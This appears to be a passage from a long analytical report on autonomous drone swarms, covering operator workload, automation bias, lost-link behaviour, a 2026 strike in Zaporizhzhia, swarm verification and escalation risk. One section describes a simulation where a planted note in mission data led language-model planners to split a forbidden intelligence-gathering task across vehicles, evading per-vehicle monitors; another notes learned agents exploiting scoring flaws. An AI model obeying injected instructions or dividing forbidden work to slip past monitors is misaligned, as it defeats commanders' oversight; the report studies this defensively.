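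Even with a manageable workload, a person may lack control. When network delays grew, the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one commander recalled. The study reports the commanders' workload but not how often they made wrong decisions. Adams calls the results a first step rather than a final solution, which seems right. They show that one trained person can direct a large group, but not that the same person could judge each of its attacks.

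### Orders in ordinary language

Many of the peaks in the commanders' workload came from preparing a tactic. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, could let a commander speak the order instead of assembling it from menus. Speech recognition software would transcribe the words, the language model would convert them into a command in the swarm's format, and the swarm's software would assign the drones. "Send six drones to watch the bridge until noon" would become a command specifying a preset behaviour, a location, the number of drones and an end time.

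Each step can introduce an error, and one misunderstood sentence can redirect the whole swarm. The speech recognition may confuse "fifteen" with "fifty", especially amid engine noise and gunfire. If the town has two bridges, the model may choose the wrong one. If the commander forgets to give an end time, the model may fill in a plausible one instead of asking. Automatic checks can reject an impossible command, such as one that needs more drones than the swarm has, but they won't catch a command to watch the wrong bridge.

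A sensible design would draw the interpreted order on the map and wait for the commander to confirm it. It would also have a separate "stop" button, so that a recall never depends on the language model. Confirmation takes some of the time that speaking saved, and commanders may check less carefully after seeing 50 correct interpretations in a row.

### Approving each target

Group commands save effort because the operator does not have to direct each machine individually. Most of that saving disappears if the operator must approve every strike, since each approval is a separate task. If each of 100 drones proposes one target every half hour, the operator receives 200 requests an hour, or one every 18 seconds. If a proper check takes two minutes, the fan-out formula gives a limit of 1,800/120 + 1 = 16 drones, and the operator would have no time for anything else. The 100 drones would send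 14 requests during a period of overload as long as the worst one at Fort Campbell. Ukrainian groups usually have three drones, well below the limit of 16.

An operator who falls behind can catch up by accepting whatever the software proposes. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on automated advice without checking it enough "automation bias". People may miss a problem because the software did not flag it, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both kinds of error in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored their instruments less well than people with no aid, and some followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

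Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, varies with experience of AI. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with a national security theme. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little experience tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to soldiers, who train on the particular system they use. Training can correct automation bias, but it can also create it, as happened when the Army taught Patriot crews to trust their software.

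Deferring to the software can be reasonable, which makes the problem harder to solve. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, of which 95 are genuine and five are mistakes, and an operator judging from the video alone would identify 80% of each kind correctly. That operator would reject four of the five mistakes but also 19 genuine targets, so only four of the 23 rejections would be correct. An operator who wanted to be right as often as possible would therefore approve everything, and would prevent none of the mistaken attacks.

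Independent judgement would cut the mistaken attacks from five to one, but the drones would not immediately attack 19 genuine targets. That is often acceptable, because a drone can usually take a second look, while nobody can undo a strike. Waiting is more harmful when the target is a missile launcher about to fire. In either case, the operator's disagreement is a useful reason to look again, even though the software is more often right.

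In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of how much a person contributes to an outcome. In essence, they calculate how uncertain the outcome remains for someone who already knows everything the automation has detected and proposed. If the operator approves every proposal, nothing remains uncertain, so the operator's causal share is zero. In the model, this share is often low even when designers give the person a major role. The result is theoretical and assumes stable conditions. It also leaves out time pressure, which would probably reduce the share further in combat.

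### Judging or only confirming

A person who approves a strike exercises judgement only if they could realistically have decided against it and stopped it. They need evidence besides the software's label, such as clear video of the target, and enough time to examine it. A refusal must also reach the drone before it attacks. An operator who sees only a red symbol marked "radar, 94%" cannot tell whether the software has identified the target correctly.

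Armed forces could include deliberately wrong proposals in exercises to test whether operators judge each proposal or only confirm it. An operator who approves 98% of the genuine targets and 98% of the false ones is only confirming them, however carefully the operator seems to study the screen. The test should use the number of drones and the pace expected in combat, because an operator who judges well with three drones may only confirm proposals when supervising 30.

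One person can also exercise judgement over a mission of 100 drones by choosing the valley, the hour, the type of target and when to stop. But the drones then select the particular targets, and hurriedly approving each attack changes little. By contrast, a Ukrainian operator who marks a vehicle on the video before any bomber moves selects the target personally. A force that wants a person to judge every strike has to base the size of its swarms on how quickly that person can check targets, not on how many drones one order can launch.

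## What happens when the link to the operator is lost?

An operator's refusal can stop an attack only if it reaches the weapon in time. Jamming, a hill or a broken antenna can block the signal, and some designers leave the radio out on purpose. Without a link, the weapon's behavior depends on rules that people wrote before launch.

### Why jamming encourages autonomy

A jammer defeats a remotely piloted drone by cutting its pilot off from the video and the controls. An army can respond by protecting the link or by building a drone that needs it less. Russia has increasingly done the second, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation. The Molniya, a foam and plywood attack drone that at first cost about $300, carries a simple machine vision system.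 An operator locks it onto a target, and if the link then fails, the software steers the drone the rest of the way. The software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but it doesn't recognise what the object is.

A second Russian drone, the V2U, searches for targets by itself. The ones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, but those intercepted in October and November had no external communication system. These later drones had no control signal for Ukrainian forces to jam, but their operators also had no way to call them off.

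By mid-2026 Russia was using a version of the Molniya drone that also works without an operator. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), it has a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Because it sends no radio signals, radio detectors cannot warn the people below. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reported on 3 July that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, had warned residents of this. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov predicts that jamming will eventually make satellite navigation impossible across Russia and Ukraine, which would push long-range drones toward autonomy as well.

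A drone can also withstand jamming without autonomy if it trails an optical fibre that carries video and orders in place of radio. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia is testing a Molniya of this kind. Its operator could still abort an attack. But CSIS notes that the cable's weight reduces range and payload, so an army that gives up the link gets a drone that can fly further and carry more explosive.

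### Five lost-link behaviours

Designers first need to decide how long a silence must last before the software treats the link as lost, because links also go silent in normal operation. The operators of some Ukrainian drone groups, for example, can transmit only once a minute. A ten-second limit would make their drones react to every pause between transmissions, while a three-minute limit could let the drones keep attacking for up to three minutes after the enemy began blocking an order to abort.

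Once the limit has passed, the weapon can do one of five things, or several in turn.

| Lost-link behaviour | Main danger | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch site | Friendly air defences may fire on a drone that cannot identify itself | The attack ends, and the drone's route may reveal its crew |
| Loiter until the link recovers | The battery may run out over a place nobody chose | Time to hide or to shoot the drone down |
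| Land or self-destruct | A live warhead lies on the ground, or explodes wherever the drone happens to be | The attack ends, and a landed drone may yield its secrets |
| Continue to the chosen target | The facts that justified the attack may have changed | Little |
| Search for new targets | The software may attack something no person has looked at | Little, unless decoys can fool the software |

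The responses to a lost link that best protect people near the target also give an enemy the most reason to jam it. This is the main reason to doubt that armies will choose those responses voluntarily. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed "communications degradation" among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

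If a drone starts searching for targets as soon as it loses contact with its operator, the enemy gains some influence over which places are in danger. A jammer beside a town, for example, would make the drone start searching near the town.

CSIS describes one case that may show such a search. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then made coordinated attacks. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones' software. However, an operator might have redirected the group, since CSIS's own account of the wreckage indicates that V2Us still carried modems in June and July of that year.

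### When permission goes stale

Suppose an operator sees an ammunition truck on an empty road, approves an attack on it and then loses contact with the drone. If the truck is moving at 54 kilometres an hour, it travels 3.6 kilometres during a four-minute outage.

A drone that flies to the truck's last known position will find an empty road or somebody else's vehicle. If it searches for the truck instead, and the truck could have gone in any direction, the search area is a circle with a radius of up to 3.6 kilometres, or about 41 square kilometres. Several similar trucks may be driving there, and picking one of them is a new choice of target, even if the drone's software still records the attack as approved.

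A drone that keeps the truck in view the whole time avoids this mistake, but the truck may now be in a village street beside a bus. The truck's crew may also have unloaded the ammunition and picked up wounded people. The operator approved the attack based on what the screen showed at the time, and even perfect tracking does not establish whether the operator would approve it again. Permission to attack a building can also become outdated, for example if soldiers leave and families move in.

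One remedy is to let permission to attack expire. If it expires after 20 seconds, the truck will have moved only 300 metres. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 560 metres in that time, so the operator could approve attacks only from within about that distance. If the truck were driving straight away from the drone, the limit would be about 250 metres. Jammers are often placed close to the targets they protect, so the operator may lose contact before the drone gets that near.

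Armies have always accepted some risk that the situation will change after they approve an attack, since nobody can recall an artillery shell. But most shells land within a minute or two, whereas a drone flying 40 kilometres without a link at 100 kilometres an hour would take 24 minutes.

### A recall that reaches only some

An operator of a group of weapons can usually reach some of them but not all. Verbruggen warns that in most situations an operator cannot expect reliable communication with every member of a swarm. If each of ten drones has a 90% chance of receiving a recall, and the losses are independent, all ten will receive it only 35% of the time. Sending the recall three times raises that figure to 99%, but drones behind the same ridge are likely to miss all three.

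The swarm's ability to survive losses then makes it harder for the operator to stop the attack. Suppose six of the ten drones receive the recall and fly home. The other four stop hearing from them, just as they would if enemy fire had destroyed the six. If the swarm assigns targets by an auction with expiring claims, the four wait for the old claims to expire and then take over those targets. The attack continues with fewer drones and may last longer than it would have without the recall. Similarly, if a swarm's leader goes home and the others have a succession rule, they may appoint a new leader and carry on.

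In a better design, each recalled drone would repeat the order to its neighbours before leaving. It would also mark its targets as cancelled, instead of just dropping its claims, so that no other drone attacks them. The order should be one that each drone can obey alone, such as "stop attacking".

If drones relay recalls to one another, an enemy who captures one drone with valid keys might send the whole swarm home. That risk seems worth taking, because a false recall usually just ends the mission, while drones that miss a real one can kill people the operator was trying to spare. Designers could therefore let any single authenticated recall stop an attack, and require stronger proof that an order to start one is genuine.

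### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the attack and reported in August that the drone that killed them had no link to an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators:

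- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition software.
- The data on a module were not encrypted. They included terrain images for navigation, and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of objects the software had learned to recognise and attack.

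On this account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software was to find a propane tank and hit it. The Insider adds that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded without reaching a tank.

The missing hardware and radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was controlling the drone. There is less public evidence about what the software did on that flight. The Times photographed modules from two other drones that had stayed largely intact, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but this does not establish how Russia used it. The investigators also all came from one side of the war.

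The drone is better described as an autonomous weapon whose software selected the tank as its target, because the software was looking for a type of object and no operator had marked a particular tank. This is debatable, since a person selected the petrol station, and if the station was the target, the software only had to choose where to hit it. In either case, nobody could stop the drone after launch, as with the ten drones near Bakhmut.

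The three people apparently died because of a navigation error, so better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them. With a working video link, a pilot might have steered around the building, or noticed people nearby and aborted the attack. But the link would not have made an abort likely, because someone had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and Gwara Media reports that Russian forces used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

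Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The Insider quotes a narrower claim from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, that this was the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. The narrower claim is safer because CSIS's report on Russian drones also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, and because a drone of this kind leaves so little evidence that earlier deaths may have gone unrecognised.

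### Evidence that disappears with the weapon

A remotely piloted drone sends its operator video that someone can save, but a drone without a link keeps its images on board, where its warhead usually destroys them. Euromaidan Press reports that, according to Beskrestnov, an autonomous Molniya that Ukrainian forces shot down had a separate circuit to set off an explosion if anyone opened its top cover. Even an unexploded drone can therefore be dangerous to examine.

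The Ukrainian investigators learned as much as they did partly because some drones failed to explode and Russia had not encrypted the data. They found mostly information from before launch, such as maps and target categories. This can show what the designers wanted the drone to attack, but not whether the camera on the fatal drone picked up three people or whether the software had mistaken something else for a tank. The investigators of the Vincennes shootdown, by contrast, could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's recorded data.

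Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a jammed drone attacks unobserved, only the decisions people made before launch remain relevant to liability. This is a fair description of many attacks deep in enemy territory, but it may go too far, since a witness or a second drone can sometimes film the strike. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) calls for an international authority to investigate such incidents, but its investigations would achieve little if the weapons kept no records.

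Verbruggen suggests that a weapon could log every decision it makes. The log would have to survive the explosion or leave the drone beforehand. Video needs too much bandwidth for a jammed link, but a record of the time, position, target category and confidence score would be far smaller. A drone could send it in a short burst just before impact, or pass it to another drone returning to base. The burst might not get through, and some forces will object that any transmission helps the enemy find their drones. Encryption would stop the enemy from reading a recovered log, but independent investigators couldn't read it either unless the army that launched the drone gave them the key.

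### Can autonomy make jamming safer?

There is a humanitarian argument for letting a weapon continue without its operator, because a jammed drone still carries a dangerous warhead. According to Trench Art, a newsletter that covers the war, radio noise can throw a drone off course, while AI guidance can still steer it to a precise hit after the operator loses contact. If an operator has just confirmed that a gun stands alone in a field, finishing the attack is probably safer than letting a jammed drone fall on the next village.

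This supports guidance to a target that a person has recently chosen, but it gives much less support to weapons that search for their own. Beskrestnov describes telling such a drone to fly in a given direction and attack the first warehouse it sees. If the drone drifts off course, the first warehouse may be the wrong one, and precise guidance will only help the drone hit it. The Zaporizhzhia strike also shows that autonomous drones can go astray. If a blinded drone can disarm its warhead before it comes down, the case for continuing the attack is also weaker, because stopping it no longer means dropping a live bomb at random.

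Commanders can limit the danger in advance with restrictions that work without a link. They can program the weapon to stop attacking after a set number of minutes and to attack only within a set area. Using both limits reduces the risk more than using either alone. If people enter an area at a steady rate per square kilometre, a weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes will encounter about 60 times as many new arrivals as one that searches 1 square kilometre for five minutes. An operator can also check a small area shortly before launch and have some confidence that it will stay empty.

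Geographic limits work only if the weapon can determine its own position, which is difficult when the enemy is jamming satellite navigation. If a drone's position could be wrong by 300 metres, its programmed boundary should lie at least 300 metres inside the real one. False navigation signals are more dangerous because they could make the software place the drone inside the permitted area after it has left.

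When either limit runs out, the weapon still has to become harmless, and some draft rules call for self-deactivation. The mechanism has to be very reliable because weapons may be launched in large numbers. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025. If one in ten of those drones had found no target and the mechanism had failed in 5% of those cases, about 11 live warheads would have been left behind that month.

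The strictest safeguard is to make the weapon depend on repeated permission. The operator's equipment sends a "continue" message every few seconds, and the weapon stops attacking if the messages stop arriving. Losing the link then has the same effect as a recall, so the drones behind the ridge stop too. But this also lets a jammer end the attack, the weakness that led Russia to remove the V2U's modem. A commander might reasonably reject the safeguard for that reason when striking a warship far out at sea, but the case for using it is much stronger when the target is a petrol station in a city.

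## Can a group of weapons be predicted and tested?

A limit on where or how long a weapon can operate restrains it regardless of what its software does. It is harder to predict what a group will do within those limits, because some of its behaviour arises from interactions between the machines rather than being programmed into any one of them. Engineers call this emergent behaviour and often want it. For example, drones that follow simple rules about their neighbours can produce an orderly search. But a group can also go wrong while every member follows its rules. Army ants follow the scent of the ants ahead, and if a column loops back onto its own trail, they may march in a circle until they die. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, argues that robot swarms modelled on animals inherit the risks of natural swarms as well as their abilities.

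### Why checking each machine is not enough

In *Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms*, Limsila, Sharma and Garcia (2025) built a swarm of three robots that search for an object and carry it away together. The robot that recognises the object plans a path for all three. But if two robots recognise it at the same time, both start planning for the whole group, and the swarm enters a state that its design does not cover.

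The fault appeared in simulation and more often on physical robots, whose timing varied more. A physical robot took about 1.6 seconds on average to move on from object detection, give or take 1.4 seconds, while most steps in the simulation varied by only 2 to 5%. No test of a single robot could have revealed the fault, because it takes two robots to cause it. Verbruggen likewise argues that engineers can verify that every node in a swarm meets its specification without having verified the swarm as a whole.

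Limsila and colleagues corrected the design with a formal language for processes that exchange messages. They added a step in which the robots agree on one planner, and the fault did not recur in simulation or on hardware. But the planner waits for every other robot to acknowledge its role, so a group of weapons built this way would also need a rule for what to do when enemy fire destroys a member.

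### How the cases multiply

If each machine can be in s states, a group of k machines has s^k joint states. In the original design, the three robots each had four main states (idle, identifying an object, planning a path and following a path), which makes 4³ = 64 joint states. An engineer could inspect all 64 by hand.

Suppose instead that 20 drones each have five modes: searching, tracking, attacking, waiting and returning. The group has 5²⁰ possible combinations of modes, or about 95 trillion. A computer checking a million per second would need about three years to check them all. Adding a 21st drone would multiply the total by five, and giving each of the original 20 a sixth mode would multiply it by about 38. The 20 drones also form 190 pairs that may interact, and 1,140 groups of three, which matter because some faults arise only when three drones interact.

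These figures still leave out positions, battery levels and messages in transit. But the group can never reach some joint states, and engineers can merge others. If the drones are identical and it matters only how many are in each mode, the 95 trillion cases shrink to 10,626. This shortcut doesn't work if it matters which drone is attacking, for example because one of them is above a school.

### Predicting movements or limiting outcomes

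A commander mainly needs to know where the group can go, how long it can keep attacking and how many strikes it can make. Designers can put firm limits on all three without predicting every movement. The commander rarely needs to know details such as which side of a hill each drone will pass.

Suppose a commander allows five strikes by 20 drones that carry two bombs each. If the drones keep count by radio, a drone that misses two reports will count three strikes when the group has made five, and may make a sixth. A safer design loads five electronic permits onto the drones before launch and uses one up for each bomb. The group then cannot exceed five strikes, however many messages it loses. If a drone crashes with an unused permit, the group makes fewer strikes than the commander allowed, which is the safer error. A drone that passes its permit to another must delete its own copy first, so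 that a lost message destroys the permit instead of duplicating it.

Horaira proves a limit of this kind for collisions between simulated drones. If no drones overlap at one step, and each chooses its next position from a region its neighbours cannot enter, none will overlap at the next. The result holds for any pattern of losses and arrivals, provided that every drone starts far enough from the others and its safety filter always finds a permitted move within its speed limit. Outside those conditions, Horaira writes, safety "becomes an empirical matter".

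Limits on where a swarm can operate and how many strikes it can make do not show that it will attack the right targets. A swarm that stays inside its assigned valley and makes only the five strikes it is allowed could still hit five civilian buses.

### What 300 successful trials establish

If a swarm fails in 1% of missions, the chance that it completes 300 missions without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A rate just under that would still mean almost ten failures in 1,000 missions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

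Aviation targets are far stricter. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) adopts a limit of one uncontrolled crash per ten million flight hours for a search-and-rescue drone, and one collision involving several drones per billion hours. Supporting the first limit by testing alone would require 1,000 drones to fly day and night for more than three years without a crash.

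The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is as doubtful for drones that fly together as it was for the Golden Horde bombs. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, flew up to eight small drones outdoors and ordered them to the same point. The drones' software detected all 140 forced collisions, an average of 3.2 seconds in advance. If these were 140 independent trials, they would support a miss rate below about 2%. But only six flights used all eight drones, and if each counts as one trial, those six support only a failure rate below about 39%.

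Trials can establish a failure rate only for the conditions in which they took place. Three hundred flights over a desert in clear weather are weak evidence of how the weapons will perform in rain, in a city or under jamming, and an enemy will look for the conditions that testers left out. Strictly speaking, a software update also means that the trials have to be repeated. Outdoor evidence is scarce. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 research papers that proposed new methods for swarms, and found that 8% included any outdoor experiment and 1% flew more than three drones.

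### Proofs, simulations and run-time checks

Formal verification can cover cases that no one has time to test. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes it as assessing whether a system satisfies a specification written in logic. One common form is model checking, in which software explores every state that a model of the system can reach. If a state violates the specification, the software can usually list the steps that led to it.

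Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus*, applied model checking to two armed drones controlled by a ground station, in a model with five global states. They checked whether the participants could act so that all of them would eventually know that the first drone had struck the target. They found that this was impossible, because the first drone reports its strike to the ground station and not to the second drone. The second drone might therefore attack a target that the first has already destroyed. Designers could fix this flaw on paper, before the drones are armed.

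A proof applies to a model of the system, and the real system may differ from that model. The 2025 survey *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* counted 117 papers that described the system as a set of states and transitions, and only 12 that used differential equations, the usual mathematics of motion. Researchers have thus checked robots' decisions much more often than their physical motion.

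Simulation can include more of that physics, and software can search it for failures. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) searched simulated groups of 5, 10 and 15 drones for failures caused by false GPS positions. It found failures more often in larger groups, where drones fly closer together and have less room to avoid each other. But a simulation can leave out problems that occur in real flight. The simulator that Phillips and colleagues used delivered every message promptly, while outdoors each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have.

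The drones coped because they checked for danger during the flight. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, and broadcast it. A drone braked and hovered if its box overlapped another drone's. When 40% of messages fail independently, the chance of losing five in a row is about 1%, so a warning usually arrived in time. The drones' computers could in theory have compared boxes from almost 4,000 drones, but the radio network would have overloaded long before that. In the second round of flights, the slowest message took about 2.8 seconds to arrive, which used up most of the four-second warning.

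Giacomossi and colleagues propose a run-time check that does not depend on the swarm software working correctly. A small monitor on separate hardware would slow a drone with a damaged motor, land it if satellite navigation became unreliable, and send it home if it lost contact with the swarm. They calculate that the design could meet the crash target if the monitor handled more than 99.91% of flight-critical faults. The monitor is so far only a design. On a weapon, a similar monitor could also block the bomb release outside a permitted area, but it could not detect whether the target was the right one.

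### What learning adds

Engineers can at least read the rules they write, but machines that learn by trial and error may find methods their designers never considered. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams, rewarding them only for staying hidden or for finding the other team. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. The researchers expected this to be the final stage, but the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulated physics let them move a box while standing on it.

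The surprise was harmless in a game, but a team of weapons that learned to maximise "targets destroyed" could exploit a scoring mistake in the same way, for example by attacking wrecks that still counted as targets.

Language models can now make a group of weapons harder to predict in another way, because they act on text that their designers have never seen. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) simulated a reconnaissance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle, each with a language model as its planner. Their orders prohibited compiling a complete intelligence profile of a facility without a commander's approval. An enemy had planted a note in the mission data telling the group to divide that task among its members, and the planners treated the note as guidance. One vehicle collected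 coordinates, another took images, a third recorded communications and the fourth mapped access routes.

Each action was permissible on its own, so the monitor on every vehicle reported no violation. A monitor for the whole mission combined the reports, detected the forbidden profile and identified the vehicles responsible. When reports were missing, it returned "unknown" instead of an all-clear. This is a sensible rule for weapons too, since jamming can hide the evidence of a violation. But a mission monitor can detect only the violations its rules cover, and this one relied on the vehicles to report their own actions honestly.

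Learned software is also harder to verify. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), one standard method of calculating where a machine could go works only for controllers with hundreds of artificial neurons, while modern motion planners have millions. The proposed solution is for the large planner to suggest a path and a small, verified controller to follow it. The proof then covers how closely the machine follows the path, but not whether the large planner chose a sensible mission.

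### One fault in every copy

Suppose each of 20 drones has a 5% chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, an average of one drone fails per mission, and the chance that all 20 fail is practically zero. Now suppose that all the drones run the same software, which fails under a condition that arises in 5% of missions. The average is still one failure per mission, but all 20 drones fail in one mission out of 20 and none fail in the rest. Testers who record only the average cannot distinguish between these two situations.

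In February 2007, a group of crewed American F-22 fighters on their way to Japan crossed the International Date Line, and a software fault disabled their navigation and other systems. They followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Having several fighters gave no protection, because they all ran the same code and met the same condition. In an armed swarm, a shared fault could cause 20 drones to mistake the same convoy of farm vehicles for a target and attack it.

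Caprio, in *The Interconnectedness of AI Systems*, suggests having drones vote on a course of action so that one unit's mistake does not spoil the mission. Voting helps when a single drone has a damaged camera, but not much when every drone has the same fault. Giving the drones software written by different teams helps less than it would if the teams' errors were independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to one specification and ran each a million times. Different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for all the programmers.

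### Systems never tested together

Mixing software from different makers also creates combinations that nobody has tested. Suppose one maker's drones treat another drone's claim on a target as expired after five seconds of silence, while an ally's drones renew their claims only every ten seconds so that they are harder for an enemy to detect. Each swarm works correctly alone, but when they operate together, the first repeatedly treats the ally's drones as lost and attacks targets that those drones are already approaching.

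Sharing a message format would not prevent this, because both swarms could read each other's messages correctly and still interpret silence differently. Mismatched assumptions can be as simple as a unit of measurement. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software supplied thruster data in imperial units and another team's software expected metric ones.

Armed forces cannot test every combination. Ten types of system form 45 pairs. If each type has three software versions in service, there are 405 pairs of versions, and testing each pair 300 times would take 121,500 trials. The drone boats that collided off California came from two rival companies, although investigators have not published evidence that a mismatch between the boats caused the collision.

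Even machines of the same type can differ. In the first round of flights by Phillips and colleagues, two of the eight drones had much longer worst-case message delays than the rest, despite identical hardware and software. Allies can reduce the danger by testing the pairs of systems they are most likely to use together, and by having untested systems attack in separate areas or at separate times.

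### Where verification has succeeded

Engineers reply that verifying a swarm is hard but possible. Verbruggen listed the obstacles but called it "not fundamentally impossible", and later work supports that judgement for some properties.

One successful approach uses repetition within the group. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) trained controllers for vehicles driving in a line, together with a formula whose value is positive in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones. If a computer can prove that the controllers never let this value fall below zero, vehicles that start safely stay safe. Training and proof took about 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six, and did not finish for 30.

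But each vehicle responds only to those near it. If every vehicle in a longer line has the same dynamics and the same arrangement of neighbours as one in the short line, the proof for the short line also covers the longer one. This let the researchers extend their result to 300 vehicles without extra computation. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) used a similar shortcut to verify a line of 50 vehicles in about 18 minutes, when the full method had again run out of time.

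| Study | What it established | Group size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Who learns of a strike | 2 drones and a ground station | Exhaustive check of a model |
| Limsila and colleagues | Only one robot plans for the group | 3 robots | Formal redesign, then simulation and hardware tests |
| Phillips and colleagues | Drones detect collisions in time to stop | 8 drones | Outdoor flights |
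| *Scalable Synthesis and Verification* | Disturbances do not grow along a line | 50 vehicles | Proof about a model |
| Zhou and colleagues | Vehicles stay safe and reach their goals | 3 vehicles, extended to 300 | Proof about a model |
| Horaira | Drones do not collide | Any number, under set conditions | Proof about a model, and simulation |

The largest numbers come from models of orderly groups. Zhou and colleagues leave communication delays, outside disturbances and real hardware to future work, and an armed swarm would face all three. Enemy fire would also keep changing the arrangement of neighbours that the shortcut depends on.

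None of these studies verified that a group attacks the right targets. The rule "attack only missile launchers" is harder to express mathematically than "stay five metres apart", because nobody can write down everything that a launcher, or a bus that resembles one, might look like to a camera. An armed force might therefore be able to prove that its drones will stay in a valley and make at most five strikes, but it would still need trials to estimate how often those strikes hit the wrong target. Until it has run enough trials, it should use the group only where civilians are very unlikely to be.

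## Could opposing weapons escalate faster than people can react?

Unlike allies, enemies do not test their swarms together before a war. When two hostile swarms meet, each must therefore respond to behaviour its designers could only guess at, and its responses trigger further responses from the other. Some researchers fear that such an exchange could escalate into serious fighting within seconds, before any commander understands how it started.

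### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made this argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. He starts from "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems where one fault quickly sets off the next. War adds to the danger because competitors hide their algorithms from each other, so neither side can work out how the two systems will interact. An enemy who does learn to predict a weapon's behaviour can also exploit it. In Foreign Policy in 2018, Scharre warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crashes" in which share prices collapse within minutes.

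Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how such an escalation might begin. During a severe political crisis, two countries deploy swarms close to each other. The software on each side has to evade or counter-attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may lose its chance to fire. Then a sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a machine malfunctions, and one swarm attacks. The other swarm is then responding to a real attack, so the fighting can escalate without a second mistake.

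During the Cold War, people had time to catch such errors. Bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought an attack with only five made no sense. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Petrov also called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and then reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm. If two swarms were a few hundred metres apart, their operators would not have time to make such a call.

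Altmann and Sauer belong to a committee that campaigns for robot arms control, and they want a ban on autonomous weapons. But some supporters of military AI share their concern about escalation. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the American military to adopt AI rapidly. Klare reports in *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?* that the commission also warned that "untested complexities of interaction" between autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation.

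### A small model of escalation

Suppose each side responds to a salvo by firing a fixed multiple of the munitions just fired at it. If the multiple is 1.2 and the first side fires ten munitions, the second fires 12, the first then fires about 14, and the tenth response is about 62 (10 × 1.2¹⁰). If the multiple is 0.8, the tenth response is about one munition (10 × 0.8¹⁰). The size of the first salvo does not affect whether the exchange grows or fades, so a single false alarm can start an escalation as well as a deliberate attack can.

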